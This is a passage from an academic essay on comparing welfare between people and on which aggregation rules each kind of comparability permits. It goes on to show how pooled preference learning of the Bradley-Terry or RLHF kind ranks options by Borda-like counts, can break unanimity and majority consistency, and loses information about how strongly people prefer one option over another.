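If annotators who never met apply "worse off" to new cases in the same way, that would be some evidence against the view that comparisons are meaningless. It would show that they share a practice for using the phrase, and Little's account explains what that practice is. Rothbard could answer that astrologers may also agree about new horoscopes. Agreement would not give him the unit he asked for, but it would give some reason to doubt his assumption that a comparison has no meaning without one, since people could tell that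 one room was hotter than another before anyone had a thermometer.

High accuracy would be much weaker evidence against the view that nobody can verify comparisons. If everyone in a society shared the Brahmin's opinion that members of his caste feel ten times as much happiness as others, an estimator trained there would learn to apply the factor of ten. It could predict local annotators' judgments as accurately as an estimator trained in a society that assumes equality could predict judgments there. The two estimators would give different results for almost every policy that affects both his caste and others, and their accuracy could not show which was right.

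Evidence about the people themselves could help. If members of both castes respond to injuries, bereavements and good news in similar ways, Harsanyi's principle counts against a tenfold difference. Researchers could also test whether an estimator's comparisons predict facts the annotators did not know, such as which of two patients asks for more pain relief. Robbins might reply that asking for pain relief is behavior, not pain, but that objection would apply equally to the belief that the patients are in pain at all.

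If comparisons are value judgments, an accurate estimator reproduces its annotators' values. Robbins accepted policies based on values as long as people acknowledged those values, and he was willing to assume equality himself. Designers who tell annotators to judge for a typical person would have to defend that instruction on moral grounds, perhaps as a way of counting everyone equally. But counting people equally means giving the same weight to equal pains, which does not require assuming that Ana's pain equals Ben's when there is good evidence that hers is worse.

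## Which ways of aggregating each kind of comparability permits

A doctor might be sure that Ana is worse off than Ben without knowing how their gains from a treatment compare. A tax official might trust comparisons of gains and losses but refuse to say who is better off overall. In *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970), Amartya Sen set up a framework for working out which rules for ranking policies each kind of comparison allows, and other economists proved many of the main results over the next decade.

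### Sen's framework

Kenneth Arrow's theory of social choice started from each person's ranking of the options. Sen extended it by starting from a utility function for each person, which gives every option a number, and looked for rules that turn any set of these functions into one overall ranking. The numbers contain more information than a ranking, but some of it may reflect an arbitrary choice of scale. Sen therefore required the overall ranking to stay the same under any rescaling that preserves all the meaningful comparisons, a requirement economists call information invariance. When fewer comparisons are meaningful, more rescalings must leave the ranking unchanged, so fewer rules meet the requirement.

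*Interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Blackorby and Bossert, 2004) surveys the results. The rules it studies must produce a ranking for every possible set of scores, and must treat two options as equally good if each person scores them the same. The ranking of two options must also depend only on people's scores for those two, a condition economists call independence. Together these assumptions imply that the only thing that matters about an option is each person's score for it. We can therefore write an option as a list of scores, such as (5, 2) if Ana's score is 5 and Ben's is 2.

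The theorems combine invariance with some of the following conditions:

- **Weak Pareto:** an option is better if everyone's score is higher.
- **Strong Pareto:** an option is better if someone's score is higher and nobody's is lower.
- **Anonymity:** exchanging scores between people makes no difference.
- **Continuity:** if one option is better than another, it remains better after small enough changes in the scores.
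- **Separability:** people who have the same score under both options do not affect how the rule ranks them.
- **Minimal equity:** when two people disagree, nobody else is affected, and one of the two is worse off either way, the rule does not always side with the better-off person.

In the table, $a$ can be any number, $b$ can be any positive number, and a subscript $i$ means that the number or transformation can differ from person to person.

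| Information assumed | Permitted change to scores | Rules that remain | Conditions used | Estimator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal, no comparability | $\phi_i(u_i)$, increasing | One person decides everything | Weak Pareto, continuity | Personal, trained on order alone |
| Cardinal, no comparability | $a_i+b_iu_i$ | One person decides everything | Weak Pareto, continuity | Personal, if gaps are real |
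| Ordinal, level comparability | $\phi(u_i)$, increasing | Maximin and other rules that look at one position | Anonymity, weak Pareto, continuity | Pooled, trained on order alone |
| Ordinal, level comparability | $\phi(u_i)$, increasing | Leximin | Anonymity, strong Pareto, separability, minimal equity | Pooled, trained on order alone |
| Cardinal, unit comparability | $a_i+bu_i$ | Utilitarian sum | Anonymity, strong Pareto | Personal, if gaps are real and share a unit |
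| Cardinal, full comparability | $a+bu_i$ | Utilitarian sum or leximin | Anonymity, strong Pareto, separability, minimal equity | Pooled, if gaps are real |

### Why separate scales lead to a dictator

Arrow proved in 1951 that if an aggregation rule uses nothing but each person's ranking, only a dictatorship satisfies his conditions. *Utility in Social Choice* (Bossert and Weymark, 2004) describes a dictator as someone whose strict preference between any two options always becomes society's preference, whatever everyone else wants.

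For example, suppose a rule for two people, Ana and Ben, ranks (5, 2) above (3, 4), as Ana prefers. Separate increasing transformations can turn Ana's 5 and 3 into 100 and 99, and Ben's 2 and 4 into 0 and 50, so the rule must also rank (100, 0) above (99, 50). Other transformations produce every other possible conflict between the two, so the rule must follow Ana's preference whenever they disagree.

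The rule cannot avoid this by ranking (5, 2) and (3, 4) equally. Ana also prefers (6, 3) to (3, 4), and Ben prefers (3, 4) to (6, 3), so the rule would have to rank those two equally as well. Then (6, 3) would be no better than (5, 2), although both people are better off with (6, 3).

Sen showed that cardinal scales don't help, even though they show how much each person gains or loses relative to other changes in that person's life. Multiplying Ana's scores by 0.5 and adding 97.5 turns 5 and 3 into 100 and 99, and multiplying Ben's by 25 and subtracting 50 turns 2 and 4 into 0 and 50. Positive affine transformations can therefore replace the increasing transformations in the argument above. This works because a gap is large or small only in comparison with another gap, and independence prevents the rule from using a third option to provide one.

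d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977) prove in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice* that a shared zero does not help either if it is arbitrary. Suppose the rule's result must not change when we add the same number to everyone's scores and multiply each person's scores by a separate number. Then we can double Ana's scores, add 1 to everybody's, and then halve Ana's. Her scores have gone up by 0.5 and Ben's by 1, so their zeros no longer match and the two scales are unrelated again.

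One way out is to give up independence, for instance by rescaling each person's scores using that person's best and worst options before adding them. Baccelli (2023), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?*, concludes that the claim that social choice requires comparisons between people is false if read narrowly, but correct if suitably revised. A rule that adds rescaled scores treats some of different people's gains as equal, whether or not its designers have evidence that they are.

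### What levels alone allow

Maximin ranks options by the score of whoever is worst off in each. It puts (2, 5) above (1, 100), and treats (2, 5) and (2, 50) as equally good because only the worst-off person's score counts. Leximin breaks such ties by comparing the scores of the next-worst-off person, and so on up the list. Sen defined it while discussing John Rawls's theory of justice. Both rules need only level comparability, because applying the same increasing transformation to everybody's scores cannot change how the rules rank the options.

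Kevin Roberts studied which aggregation rules are possible when welfare levels are comparable between people in a 1980 paper. According to Blackorby and Bossert's theorem for this case, the only rules that satisfy anonymity, weak Pareto and continuity are those that depend on the welfare level at a single position in the distribution. That position can be the bottom, the top or somewhere in between, such as the median. The theorem does not cover leximin, because leximin violates continuity. It ranks (1, 100) above (1, 3), but if the person with 1 in the first option loses a millionth of a unit, it ranks (1, 3) higher.

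A rule that compares only levels of welfare cannot give moderate priority to the worse off. Suppose Ben scores 2 under one policy and 1 under another, while Ana scores 5 and 100. The rule can use only the order of these four scores, which stays the same if 1, 2, 5 and 100 become 1, 90, 95 and 100. Under the policy Ben prefers, he gains 1 and Ana loses 95 on the original scores, but he gains 89 and she loses 5 on the transformed ones. The rule has to decide both cases the same way. d'Aspremont and Gevers prove that with anonymity, strong Pareto and separability, a rule based on levels must favor the worse-off person in all such conflicts or the better-off person in all of them. Minimal equity excludes the second option, which leaves leximin.

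If Carla joins Ana and Ben, leximin ranks (1.5, 3, 100) above (1, 100, 100), because the worst-off person gains and the person who loses is still better off. For the same reason, it ranks (2, 3, 3) above (1.5, 3, 100). Together, these two steps mean that one person's gain of 1 unit outweighs losses of 97 units for each of the other two, and it would outweigh the same loss for each of a million others.

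In 1976 the economist Peter Hammond had derived leximin without an invariance requirement, by assuming directly that the worse-off person should win conflicts like Ben's with Ana. People who find that assumption convincing have a reason to adopt leximin even if they can measure gains. Someone who adopts it only because gains are hard to measure has a weaker case. D'Aspremont and Gevers warn against choosing leximin because it seems to need less information than the sum, since they think the information for either rule is equally hard to get once comparisons between people are allowed. For estimators there is a real difference, because rankings are easier to collect than judgments about the sizes of gaps, but that doesn't justify letting one person's tiny gain outweigh everyone else's losses.

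### Why comparable gains lead to the sum

With unit comparability, everyone's scores share a unit but each person can have a separate zero. d'Aspremont and Gevers prove that the utilitarian sum is then the only rule that satisfies independence, anonymity and strong Pareto. They adapted the proof from John Milnor's 1954 result about decisions under uncertainty, and Roberts also gave a version in 1980.

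To see how it works, take (1, 6, 5) and (4, 2, 6), which both total 12.

1. By anonymity, we can put each list in increasing order without changing how good it is. This gives (1, 5, 6) and (2, 4, 6).
2. Because each person's zero is arbitrary, we can subtract a different number for each position, as long as we subtract it from both lists. Subtracting 1, 4 and 6 gives (0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0).
3. These lists contain the same numbers in a different order, so by anonymity they are equally good. The original options must therefore be equally good too.

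Repeating the first two steps reduces any two lists with equal totals to zeros, so options with equal totals are always equally good. Together with strong Pareto, this implies that when totals differ, the option with the larger total is better. For example, (1, 6, 5.5) is better than (1, 6, 5), which is as good as (4, 2, 6), so (1, 6, 5.5) is also better than (4, 2, 6).

The proof is short because the assumption about zeros already rules out any concern for how welfare is distributed. Someone who values equality would rank (5, 5) above (10, 0). But adding 10 to all of Ben's scores turns these into (5, 15) and (10, 10), so the second option now looks equal instead of the first. If levels are not comparable, there is no fact about which option is more equal, so the rule cannot take equality of welfare into account. A utilitarian can still favor equal incomes because of diminishing marginal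 utility.

### What levels and gains allow together

d'Aspremont and Gevers consider full comparability the only natural assumption once somebody allows comparisons between people. They asked which rules other than the sum and leximin it permits. In 1978, Robert Deschamps and Gevers gave a partial answer for groups of at least three people. Any rule that satisfies anonymity, strong Pareto, minimal equity and separability must either be leximin or agree with the sum whenever the totals differ. Eric Maskin showed in the same year that replacing minimal equity with continuity leaves only the sum.

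The theorem's choice between adding and leximin depends heavily on separability, which requires that people whose scores are the same under two policies not affect how those policies are ranked. Consider a rule that multiplies the lowest score by 3, the middle score by 2 and the highest by 1 before adding them. It moderately favors the worse off, and applying the same positive affine transformation to everyone's scores never changes its rankings. But suppose Ana and Ben would have (0, 10) under one policy and (3, 5) under another, while Carla has the same score under both. If her score is −1, the totals are 7 and 8, so the second policy wins. If it is 20, they are 40 and 39, so the first wins. Someone who thinks Carla's situation could reasonably matter, perhaps because it affects how unequal the whole group is, has no reason to accept the theorem's choice between adding and leximin.

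### Where learned estimators fall

Personal estimators trained only on rankings are in Arrow's setting, because we can apply a different increasing transformation to each person's scores without changing how well the estimators fit the training data. Suppose Ana scores 1 and Ben 3 under one policy, and Ana scores 4 and Ben 2 under another. Maximin and the sum both rank the second policy higher. If we add 10 to Ana's scores, maximin ranks the first higher, since the lowest scores are now 3 and 2. If we instead multiply Ben's scores by 10, the totals become 31 and 24, so the sum ranks the first higher.

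A pooled estimator applies one function to everybody, so any unknown transformation of its scores is the same for everyone. Two pooled estimators that put all situations in the same order will always rank policies the same way under maximin and leximin, even if they space their scores differently. Their rankings by sum can still differ, as those of estimators A and B did for policies 1 and 2.

The support for a worst-off rule depends on the stipulation that a description is equally good for everyone it fits, and on the estimator ranking very different situations correctly. The ETHICS labels compare scenarios only within sets, so we can't tell from them whether Ana's worst day is worse than Ben's. Maximin is also very sensitive to mistakes. If an estimator drastically underrates one description in a thousand, it will underrate about ten people in a population of 10,000, and the apparently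 worst-off person may well be one of them. Pataranutaporn and colleagues found that language models' predictions of life satisfaction were least accurate for the least satisfied people, the people a worst-off rule needs to identify.

For personal estimators, accepting the gaps between Bradley-Terry scores as real makes each person's scale cardinal, but Sen's result shows that this alone doesn't help with aggregation. The sum also needs a shared unit. Each person's unit depends on how noisy their choices are, so adding the scores assumes that the same amount of noise corresponds to the same amount of welfare for everyone. If an improvement is worth 2 units of welfare to both Ana and Ben, but Ben's choices are twice as noisy, the fitted gaps will be 2 for Ana and 1 for Ben, and the sum will count her improvement twice as much as his.

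For a pooled estimator, treating the gaps between scores as meaningful is enough to give full comparability. Welfare can then be aggregated by summing, or by rules that give some priority to the worse off without going as far as leximin.

Someone could go further and accept the absolute size of the gaps, so that a gap of 1 is a definite amount of welfare and only a shared additive constant is arbitrary. Blackorby and Bossert report that anonymity, strong Pareto, continuity and separability then leave a family of rules, the Kolm-Pollak rules, for groups of three or more. One member is the plain sum. The others rank options by

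$$-\left(e^{-\gamma u_1}+e^{-\gamma u_2}+\dots+e^{-\gamma u_n}\right),$$

where a larger $\gamma$ gives more priority to people with low scores. As $\gamma$ approaches zero the ranking approaches the sum's, and as it grows the ranking approaches maximin's.

On estimator A's scores, policy 1 gives (5, 0) and policy 2 gives (1, 2). The formula chooses policy 1 when $\gamma$ is below about 0.38 and policy 2 when it is higher, so it chooses policy 2 at $\gamma = 0.5$. If the training judgments had been twice as noisy, all of A's fitted scores would have been half as large, and the same formula, with $\gamma$ still at 0.5, would have chosen policy 1. A designer who uses such a rule should therefore tie $\gamma$ to the gap between two named situations, so that it changes with the unit. The plain sum does not have this problem, because halving every score halves every total and leaves the ranking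 unchanged.

### Adding gains and adding welfare

In *The Sum of Well-Being* (2023), Jacob Nebel points out that unit comparability lets us add Ana's gain in welfare to Ben's, but doesn't let us add their levels of welfare to get a total welfare. He compares welfare to temperature. If two systems are both at 2 degrees Celsius, adding the readings gives 4, which is the sum of their differences from the freezing point of water, not the sum of their temperatures.

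The distinction affects which policy ranks first only when the number of people varies. With full comparability we can compare averages, because the average can be defined, as Nebel does, as the level from which everyone's differences add up to zero. Two people with scores of 2 and 4 have a lower average than one person with 3.5, wherever the zero is. Comparing totals requires a zero that is not arbitrary. Nebel lists several candidates, including the value of a life whose existence makes the world neither better nor worse and the value that all lives approach as they get shorter. He argues that choosing one of these and labeling it zero is not enough, just as labeling the freezing point of water zero does not mean that freezing water has no temperature.

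Length has a true zero because we can lay two rods end to end, and their combined length is the sum of their lengths. A rod of zero length would add nothing. Nebel looks for a similar way to combine lives, for instance by imagining someone living one life after another. He finds that every proposal depends on highly controversial claims about what is good, and he leaves open whether such a sum exists.

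### What justifies the comparisons

All of these theorems establish which rules remain if certain comparisons are meaningful, but not whether those comparisons are meaningful. Caradonna and Raines quote a 2004 overview in which Marc Fleurbaey and Peter Hammond list "the failure to explain how interpersonal comparisons of utility are to be interpreted" among the framework's serious defects. Caradonna and Raines respond by deriving comparisons from a shared unit of measurement, and prove that a planner who uses those comparisons and otherwise satisfies Arrow's axioms must be a utilitarian.

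The criticism is fair, but the classification is no less useful to someone designing an estimator, because the table shows which claims they would have to defend. Adding scores requires a claim about gains, while helping the worst off requires one about levels, and evidence for one claim may not support the other.

### Whether invariance is a fair requirement

A deeper objection is that information invariance excludes too much. Morreau and Weymark (2016) argue in *Measurement Scales and Welfarist Social Choice* that the framework does not distinguish real changes in welfare from changes in the scale used to measure it.

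Suppose life expectancy is the right measure of welfare. A rule maximizes total years if everyone can expect at least 25 years under both options, and otherwise chooses the option whose lowest life expectancy is higher. Option $x$ gives Ana 40 years and Ben 70, and option $y$ gives them 50 each. Both exceed 25 years under either option, so the rule chooses $x$, which totals 110 years against 100 for $y$.

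Suppose a disaster halves all these figures, to (20, 35) and (25, 25). Ana would fall short of 25 years under $x$, so $y$ wins. Now suppose a statistician records the reduced figures in half-years. The numbers are again (40, 70) and (50, 50), but $y$ should still win, because changing the unit does not help Ana. Sen's framework excludes this rule because it requires the same numbers to always give the same ranking. Sen had observed in 1977 that the framework does not distinguish a general increase in welfare from a smaller unit of measurement.

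Morreau and Weymark propose attaching a description of the scale to every set of numbers. Invariance then applies only when the numbers and the scale change together. A rule must still give the same answer in years and half-years, but invariance no longer restricts how the rule responds to real changes in people's lives.

Nebel (2023), in *Ethics without numbers*, reaches a similar conclusion by stating rules in terms of levels of welfare instead of numbers. One of his example rules picks a level and ranks options by how many people they put above it, using leximin to break ties. This rule satisfies anonymity, strong Pareto and separability, and needs only ordinal comparisons. But it violates the invariance requirement for comparable levels, because a real change in everyone's welfare can move people across that level without changing their order.

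A pooled estimator trained on order alone could support this rule if its designers specified the level by naming a situation. If the level is $y$ in the earlier four-situation example, policy 1 puts one person above it and policy 2 puts none, so policy 1 wins. If the level is $w$, policy 2 wins by two people to one. Estimators A and B agree in both cases, as would any other estimator with the same order. So designers could do more with a reliable ranking than the table suggests, if they can defend their choice of level.

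Nebel uses a similar rule against Arrow's theorem. Each person has a separate level, and an option is better if it puts more people above their own levels, with a fixed order of people to break ties. This isn't a dictatorship, since the option Ana prefers can lose to one that puts two other people above their levels. Nebel also denies that the rule compares people's welfare. We could count how many objects are above a certain temperature or a certain mass without claiming that any of them is hotter than another is heavy. Nebel is right that the rule itself makes no such comparison. But if Ana's level were a comfortable retirement and Ben's were bare survival, Ben could reasonably ask why, and it is hard to see how to answer him without comparing their lives.

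Nebel accepts that, other things equal, a theory that satisfies invariance is better than one that doesn't. He denies only that we must accept invariance because of the limits of measurement.

None of this gives a designer a reason to add scores trained on order alone. Morreau and Weymark's framework does permit it, because it allows almost any rule for one chosen scale as long as the rule is translated correctly to other scales. One designer could declare that $w$, $x$, $y$ and $z$ count for 0, 1, 2 and 5, as on estimator A's scale, and consistently add those numbers. Another could declare that they count for 0, 4, 5 and 6, as on B's. Each would be making an ethical judgment about how much each step matters, and the workers' rankings of the four situations would not support either judgment.

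## Pooling comparisons from people who disagree

A pooled estimator usually learns from many annotators, who can disagree without anyone making a mistake. Suppose 60% of people would gain 1 unit of welfare from option A over option B, while the other 40% would gain 10 units from B over A. On average people are better off with B, by $0.4\times10-0.6\times1=3.4$ units. But if everyone reports their preference faithfully, A wins 60% of the comparisons, and the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores put A ahead by

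$$\ln\frac{0.6}{0.4}\approx0.41.$$

The gap would be the same whether the minority stood to gain 1,000 units or a hundredth of a unit. In a model of one person, a gap of 0.41 describes somebody who wavers between two nearly equal options, but each person in this population has a consistent preference. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) call the person described by such scores a "mythical user" in *Distortion of AI Alignment*. A utilitarian who added the scores for 100 people from this population would estimate that choosing A over B produces a gain of 41, when it would actually reduce their total utility by 340 units.

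Hendrycks and colleagues asked annotators to judge for a typical person, but this doesn't solve the problem. The typical person prefers A, so the labels would omit the minority's preference.

### Averaging choices and averaging utilities

When people choose with random error, their comparisons contain some information about strength of preference. Suppose each person follows a Bradley-Terry model with a noise level of 1, and that 60% of people would gain 1 unit from A while 40% would lose 10. The first group chooses A 73% of the time, and the second almost never does. A then wins 44% of the comparisons, so the pooled fit correctly ranks B higher, but by 0.25 units instead of the true average of 3.4. With a 70/30 split, A wins 51% and the fit ranks A higher, even though choosing A lowers average utility by 2.3 units.

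The pooled data show the average of people's choice probabilities, and a utilitarian needs the average of their utility gaps. If person $i$ gains $\Delta_i$ from A over B, then in general

$$\frac1n\sum_i\sigma(\Delta_i)\;\neq\;\sigma\Big(\frac1n\sum_i\Delta_i\Big),$$

because choice rates barely change once a gap is large. If they instead followed a straight line, say 50% plus 5 points for each unit of gain, A would win 33% of comparisons in the 60/40 case. That is 17 points below half, which corresponds to exactly −3.4 units.

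More data of the same kind cannot correct the error. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that unless the curve is a straight line, two populations can produce identical choice rates and still differ in total welfare. For example, A and B split the comparisons evenly if everyone is indifferent. They also split evenly if 68.4% of people gain 1 unit from A and the rest lose 10, in which case A is worse by 2.5 units on average. Swapping the labels gives a third population with the same even split in which A is better by 2.5. Knowing which comparisons came from the same person can help. Halpern and colleagues report that, under certain structural conditions, two comparisons per annotator are enough to identify the mix of preferences in the population.

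*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) works out how much each person counts in the pooled fit. It assumes that utility is a weighted sum of known features and that the feature differences between paired options follow a normal distribution. The fit then points in the direction of a weighted average of people's preferences. Each person's weight is the average of $p(1-p)$ over the pairs, where $p$ is that person's chance of choosing one of the two options. People with firm preferences therefore get less weight. For example, a pair on which someone chooses the same way 73% of the time contributes 0.20 to their average, compared with 0.01 if they do so 99% of the time.

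Under Aouad and colleagues' formula, a person's weight shrinks in proportion as their preferences grow stronger, so their influence, which is strength times weight, levels off instead of vanishing. For someone whose utility gaps have a standard deviation of 1, making all their preferences ten times as strong multiplies their influence by about 1.9, and so does making them a hundred times as strong. Aouad and colleagues say that the people who care most end up ignored, but their formula implies that these people still get something like one vote each.

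### What pooled scores rank by

With more than two options, the fit has to reconcile many win rates at once. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that it then ranks the options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by the share of comparisons it wins, averaged over the other options.

The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, a separate free score for every option, and a penalty on large scores so that a best fit exists. The theorem is easiest to understand without the penalty. At the best fit, each option's predicted win rate, averaged over its opponents, must then equal its observed average. An option's predicted average rises with its score, so the scores and the observed averages come in the same order. According to Halpern and colleagues, a version of the equality between predicted and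 observed averages appears in a 1929 paper by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo. They also state the theorem for options that occur with unequal frequency, in which case common opponents count for more.

Suppose we add a third option, C, to the 60/40 case. The majority ranks the options A, B, C, and the minority ranks them B, C, A.

| Option | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
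|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The pooled fit now puts B ahead of A by 0.31, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. If the majority had instead ranked C between A and B, and the minority had ranked it last, A would lead with an average of 80% to B's 40%. So the order of two situations can depend on which others are in the dataset.

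In the table, the new ranking happens to match total welfare if the minority hates A, but Borda counts don't show whether it does. Suppose the majority values A, B and C at 10, 1 and 0, and the minority values them at 0, 2 and 1. The averages are 6, 1.4 and 0.4. A is best on average and wins every majority contest, yet the pooled fit ranks B first. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that such cases exist and that no deterministic method can always recover the order of average utilities from pooled comparisons, even with unlimited data.

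They also show that a Borda count takes the percentile at which each person ranks an option among all the options, and averages it over people. Intensity gets lost because someone who would suffer terribly under A can rank it no lower than last, and the distance between last and first is the same for someone who barely cares.

Pooled comparisons rank options correctly by average utility if individual departures from that average follow the same distribution for every option, are independent across options, and have a distribution that is not too unusual. This might be roughly true of ice cream flavors, but it is a poor assumption for a catalogue of life events, since people probably differ much more about having a child than about finding a coin.

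Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger with an imaginary chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students. A model trained on their pooled preferences learns to leave the grant out, which slightly helps the majority and greatly harms students who need the money.

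They propose learning a distribution of scores for each option instead of a single number, so that a wide distribution signals disagreement. They tested this on a dataset in which some raters had compared chatbot answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The share of variation explained by the answers was 0.89 and 0.77 for models trained on each kind of rating separately, and 0.53 for a model trained on the mixture, so the method detected that the raters were applying different standards. Penalizing answers with wide distributions also reduced how often the model preferred a harmful answer to a safe one on prompts designed to elicit harm, from 25.1% for an ordinary reward model to 13.4% for the better variant of the method. These results are useful for grading chatbots, but the method does not recover average welfare. In the 60/40 case, a small gap between scores with a narrow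 spread and a large gap with a wide spread both predict that A wins 60% of the time, and both put A ahead.

### Failures of unanimity and majority

The Borda theorem gives every option its own score, whereas an estimator's scores for new descriptions have to come from shared features. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, study the simplest version, in which each option has known features and its score is a weighted sum of them. They ask whether the fitted scores meet two conditions:

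- **Unanimity**, which is the weak Pareto condition again: an option that everyone prefers gets the higher score.
- **Pairwise majority consistency**: if the majority's preferences on all pairs form a ranking, and some weighted sum can produce it, the scores follow that ranking.

They prove that fitting the weights by minimizing a convex loss, under mild conditions that the Bradley-Terry loss meets, can violate both.

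In a small example, four towns differ in how busy and how green they are. Of the people comparing them, 60% gain 1 unit of utility per point of bustle and the other 40% lose 1 unit, but everyone gains 0.1 units per point of greenery. Everyone compares every pair of towns and truthfully reports which they prefer.

| Town | Bustle | Greenery | Utility for the 60% | Utility for the 40% | Fitted score |
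|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 100 | 0 | 100 | −100 | 0.46 |
| Q | 90 | 50 | 95 | −85 | 0.35 |
| R | 0 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.006 |
| S | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Everyone prefers R to S, but R gets the lower score because the best fit gives greenery a negative weight. The vote between P and Q splits 60/40, just like the vote between P and S, so the best fit puts a sizable gap between P and Q. They are almost equally busy, and the easiest way to separate them is to penalize Q for its 50 points of greenery. The unanimous vote for R favors a positive weight, but it has little effect because R is only 5 points greener than S. The majority ranking is P, Q, R, S, so this fit also violates majority consistency.

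Ge and colleagues show that when scores must be weighted sums, every rule that uses only the winner of each majority contest violates unanimity in some cases. They design a rule that satisfies both conditions. It fills the ranking from the top, choosing for each position the option that wins the most majority contests among those a weighted sum could place there without violating unanimity.

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, prove that unanimity can still fail when the score is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or comes from a neural network with suitably bounded weights and one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two. Their counterexamples use more options as the model grows, with 112 for polynomials of degree 10. The theorem therefore rules out a general guarantee but does not show how often a large network would violate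 unanimity on real data.

Hollender and Kraiczy also find that choosing the right comparisons partly fixes the problem. If the feature differences between paired options are spread evenly over all directions and have equal length, a linear fit satisfies unanimity under suitable assumptions, though majority consistency can still fail. In the towns example, equal lengths would have kept the 5-point difference in greenery from being outweighed. They apply their result mainly to principles such as helpfulness and harmlessness, treating each as a voter. An answer that is better on every principle can then receive a lower reward. This is a defect in grading answers, but not directly a finding about anyone's welfare.

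In *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (October 2026), Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy impose both conditions by adding a separate correction to each option's linear score. They use linear programming to find the smallest total correction that satisfies the conditions by a chosen margin. When majority preferences form a cycle, one of their programs drops just enough of them to break it. They prove that the total correction stays below a constant if the required margin is inversely proportional to the square of the number of options, and they give a case that needs a correction that large.

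Corrections exist only for options in the training data, so an estimator can't apply them to a new description. Nasipuri and colleagues therefore give a second method that also counts the violations left in the linear part, and reduces both together. On a dataset with labels from individual annotators, the second method's linear scores had 16.12% fewer violations than those from a linear Bradley-Terry fit. They also note that Ge and colleagues' proof contains an incorrect value, which can be corrected without affecting the theorem.

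Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, give a more favorable result for datasets where only one person labels each pair, as in many chatbot datasets. They show that the pooled fit then satisfies majority consistency if scores are otherwise unrestricted. But the "majority" here is the one annotator's choice. In the 60/40 case, that annotator prefers B 40% of the time, so the label contradicts the population's majority that often. When pairs have several labels, Xiao and colleagues recommend replacing them with the majority label before training. The fit then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many majority contests they win.

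A utilitarian should treat unanimity and majority consistency very differently. Ranking options by total welfare satisfies unanimity, because an option that is better for everyone has the higher total. Majority consistency requires A to beat B in the 60/40 case, even though B has the higher total welfare. Fixing violations of majority consistency therefore makes the scores match the majority's preferences more closely, but can make them less accurate as estimates of welfare.

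### The sign estimator

Aouad and colleagues propose the sign estimator, which aims to estimate average utility by using majorities. Ordinary training penalizes a pair according to the size of the gap between its scores. The sign estimator counts only whether the chosen option has the higher score, and picks the scores that agree with the most choices.

If disagreement is symmetric, the majority choice between two options is the one with the higher average utility. Symmetric means that, for any two options, as many people have a utility gap above the average by any given amount as have one below it by that amount. Suppose the average gap is zero. Each person with a gap of 3 then has a counterpart with a gap of −3, and because the logistic curve is symmetric too, their choice rates average to exactly one half. A positive average gap raises every rate, so the option with the higher average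 utility wins a majority. The size of that majority does not determine the size of the average gap. The ordinary fit can still go wrong under this assumption, because it is fitted to the sizes of all the majorities at once.

In general, the sign estimator recovers only the order of the options' average utilities. If utility is a weighted sum of known features and the options are varied enough, it recovers the average weights up to a common multiple, which gives a cardinal scale with an unknown unit. Conjoint measurement also derives a cardinal scale from ordinal data by assuming additive structure. The averages are also in units of choice noise, which Aouad and colleagues assume is the same for everyone.

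The 60/40 case violates symmetry because the average gain from A is −3.4, with 60% of people 4.4 above it and 40% of people 6.6 below. With faithful reports, the sign estimator chooses A, as the ordinary fit does. This asymmetry is likely wherever a policy helps many people a little and harms a few people a lot.

Aouad and colleagues tested the method on simulated people, calibrated to real users, who compared text from language models. They did not impose symmetry. The angle between the estimated weights and the true average weights fell from 63° to 41°, and the share of comparisons on which the estimate disagreed with the population's average preference fell from 12% to 8%. Despite this improvement, the spacing of the scores is still quite inaccurate at an angle of 41°.

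### Distortion

If comparisons cannot identify the best option, we can still measure how bad the chosen one might be. Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein introduced such a measure, called distortion, in 2006. It is the largest possible ratio of the highest total utility of any option to the total utility of the option a rule picks, across all utilities consistent with the information the rule receives.

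Without some limit on utilities, the ratio can be arbitrarily large, since the minority in the 60/40 case might care a million times as much as the majority. The classic results therefore assume that each person's utilities are normalized, for example to be nonnegative and sum to 1. Under that assumption, choosing A is worst when the majority values both options at ½ and the minority values A at 0 and B at 1. The average utility is then 0.3 for A and 0.7 for B, a ratio of about 2.3. By the same reasoning, choosing B could give a ratio as high as 4, so following the majority is safer. If everyone's utilities instead run from exactly 0 to 1, the majority's choice between two options always has the higher total, but only because the normalization assumes that everyone's preference is equally strong.

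The classic bounds get worse as the number of options $m$ grows. Gölz and colleagues report that a rule that picks a single winner from rankings has a distortion that grows at least as fast as $m^2$, and that rules that use chance do no better than $\sqrt m$. The Borda count has infinite distortion. For example, if three equal groups have different favorites but all rank the same fourth option second, that option wins even though it may be worth nothing to anyone.

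Gölz and colleagues obtain much better bounds by assuming that each person follows a Bradley-Terry model. Utilities lie between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is the inverse of the noise level $s$ in the earlier formula, so a larger $\beta$ means more reliable choices. If each person supplies one comparison and there are many options, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$D(\beta)=\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}.$$

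The pooled Bradley-Terry fit has a proven upper bound of $D(\beta)^2$ and a proven lower bound that, for large $\beta$, approaches $\beta$, which is about twice the best possible value.

| $\beta$ | Chance of choosing an option worth 1 over one worth 0 | Best possible guarantee | Upper bound for the pooled fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
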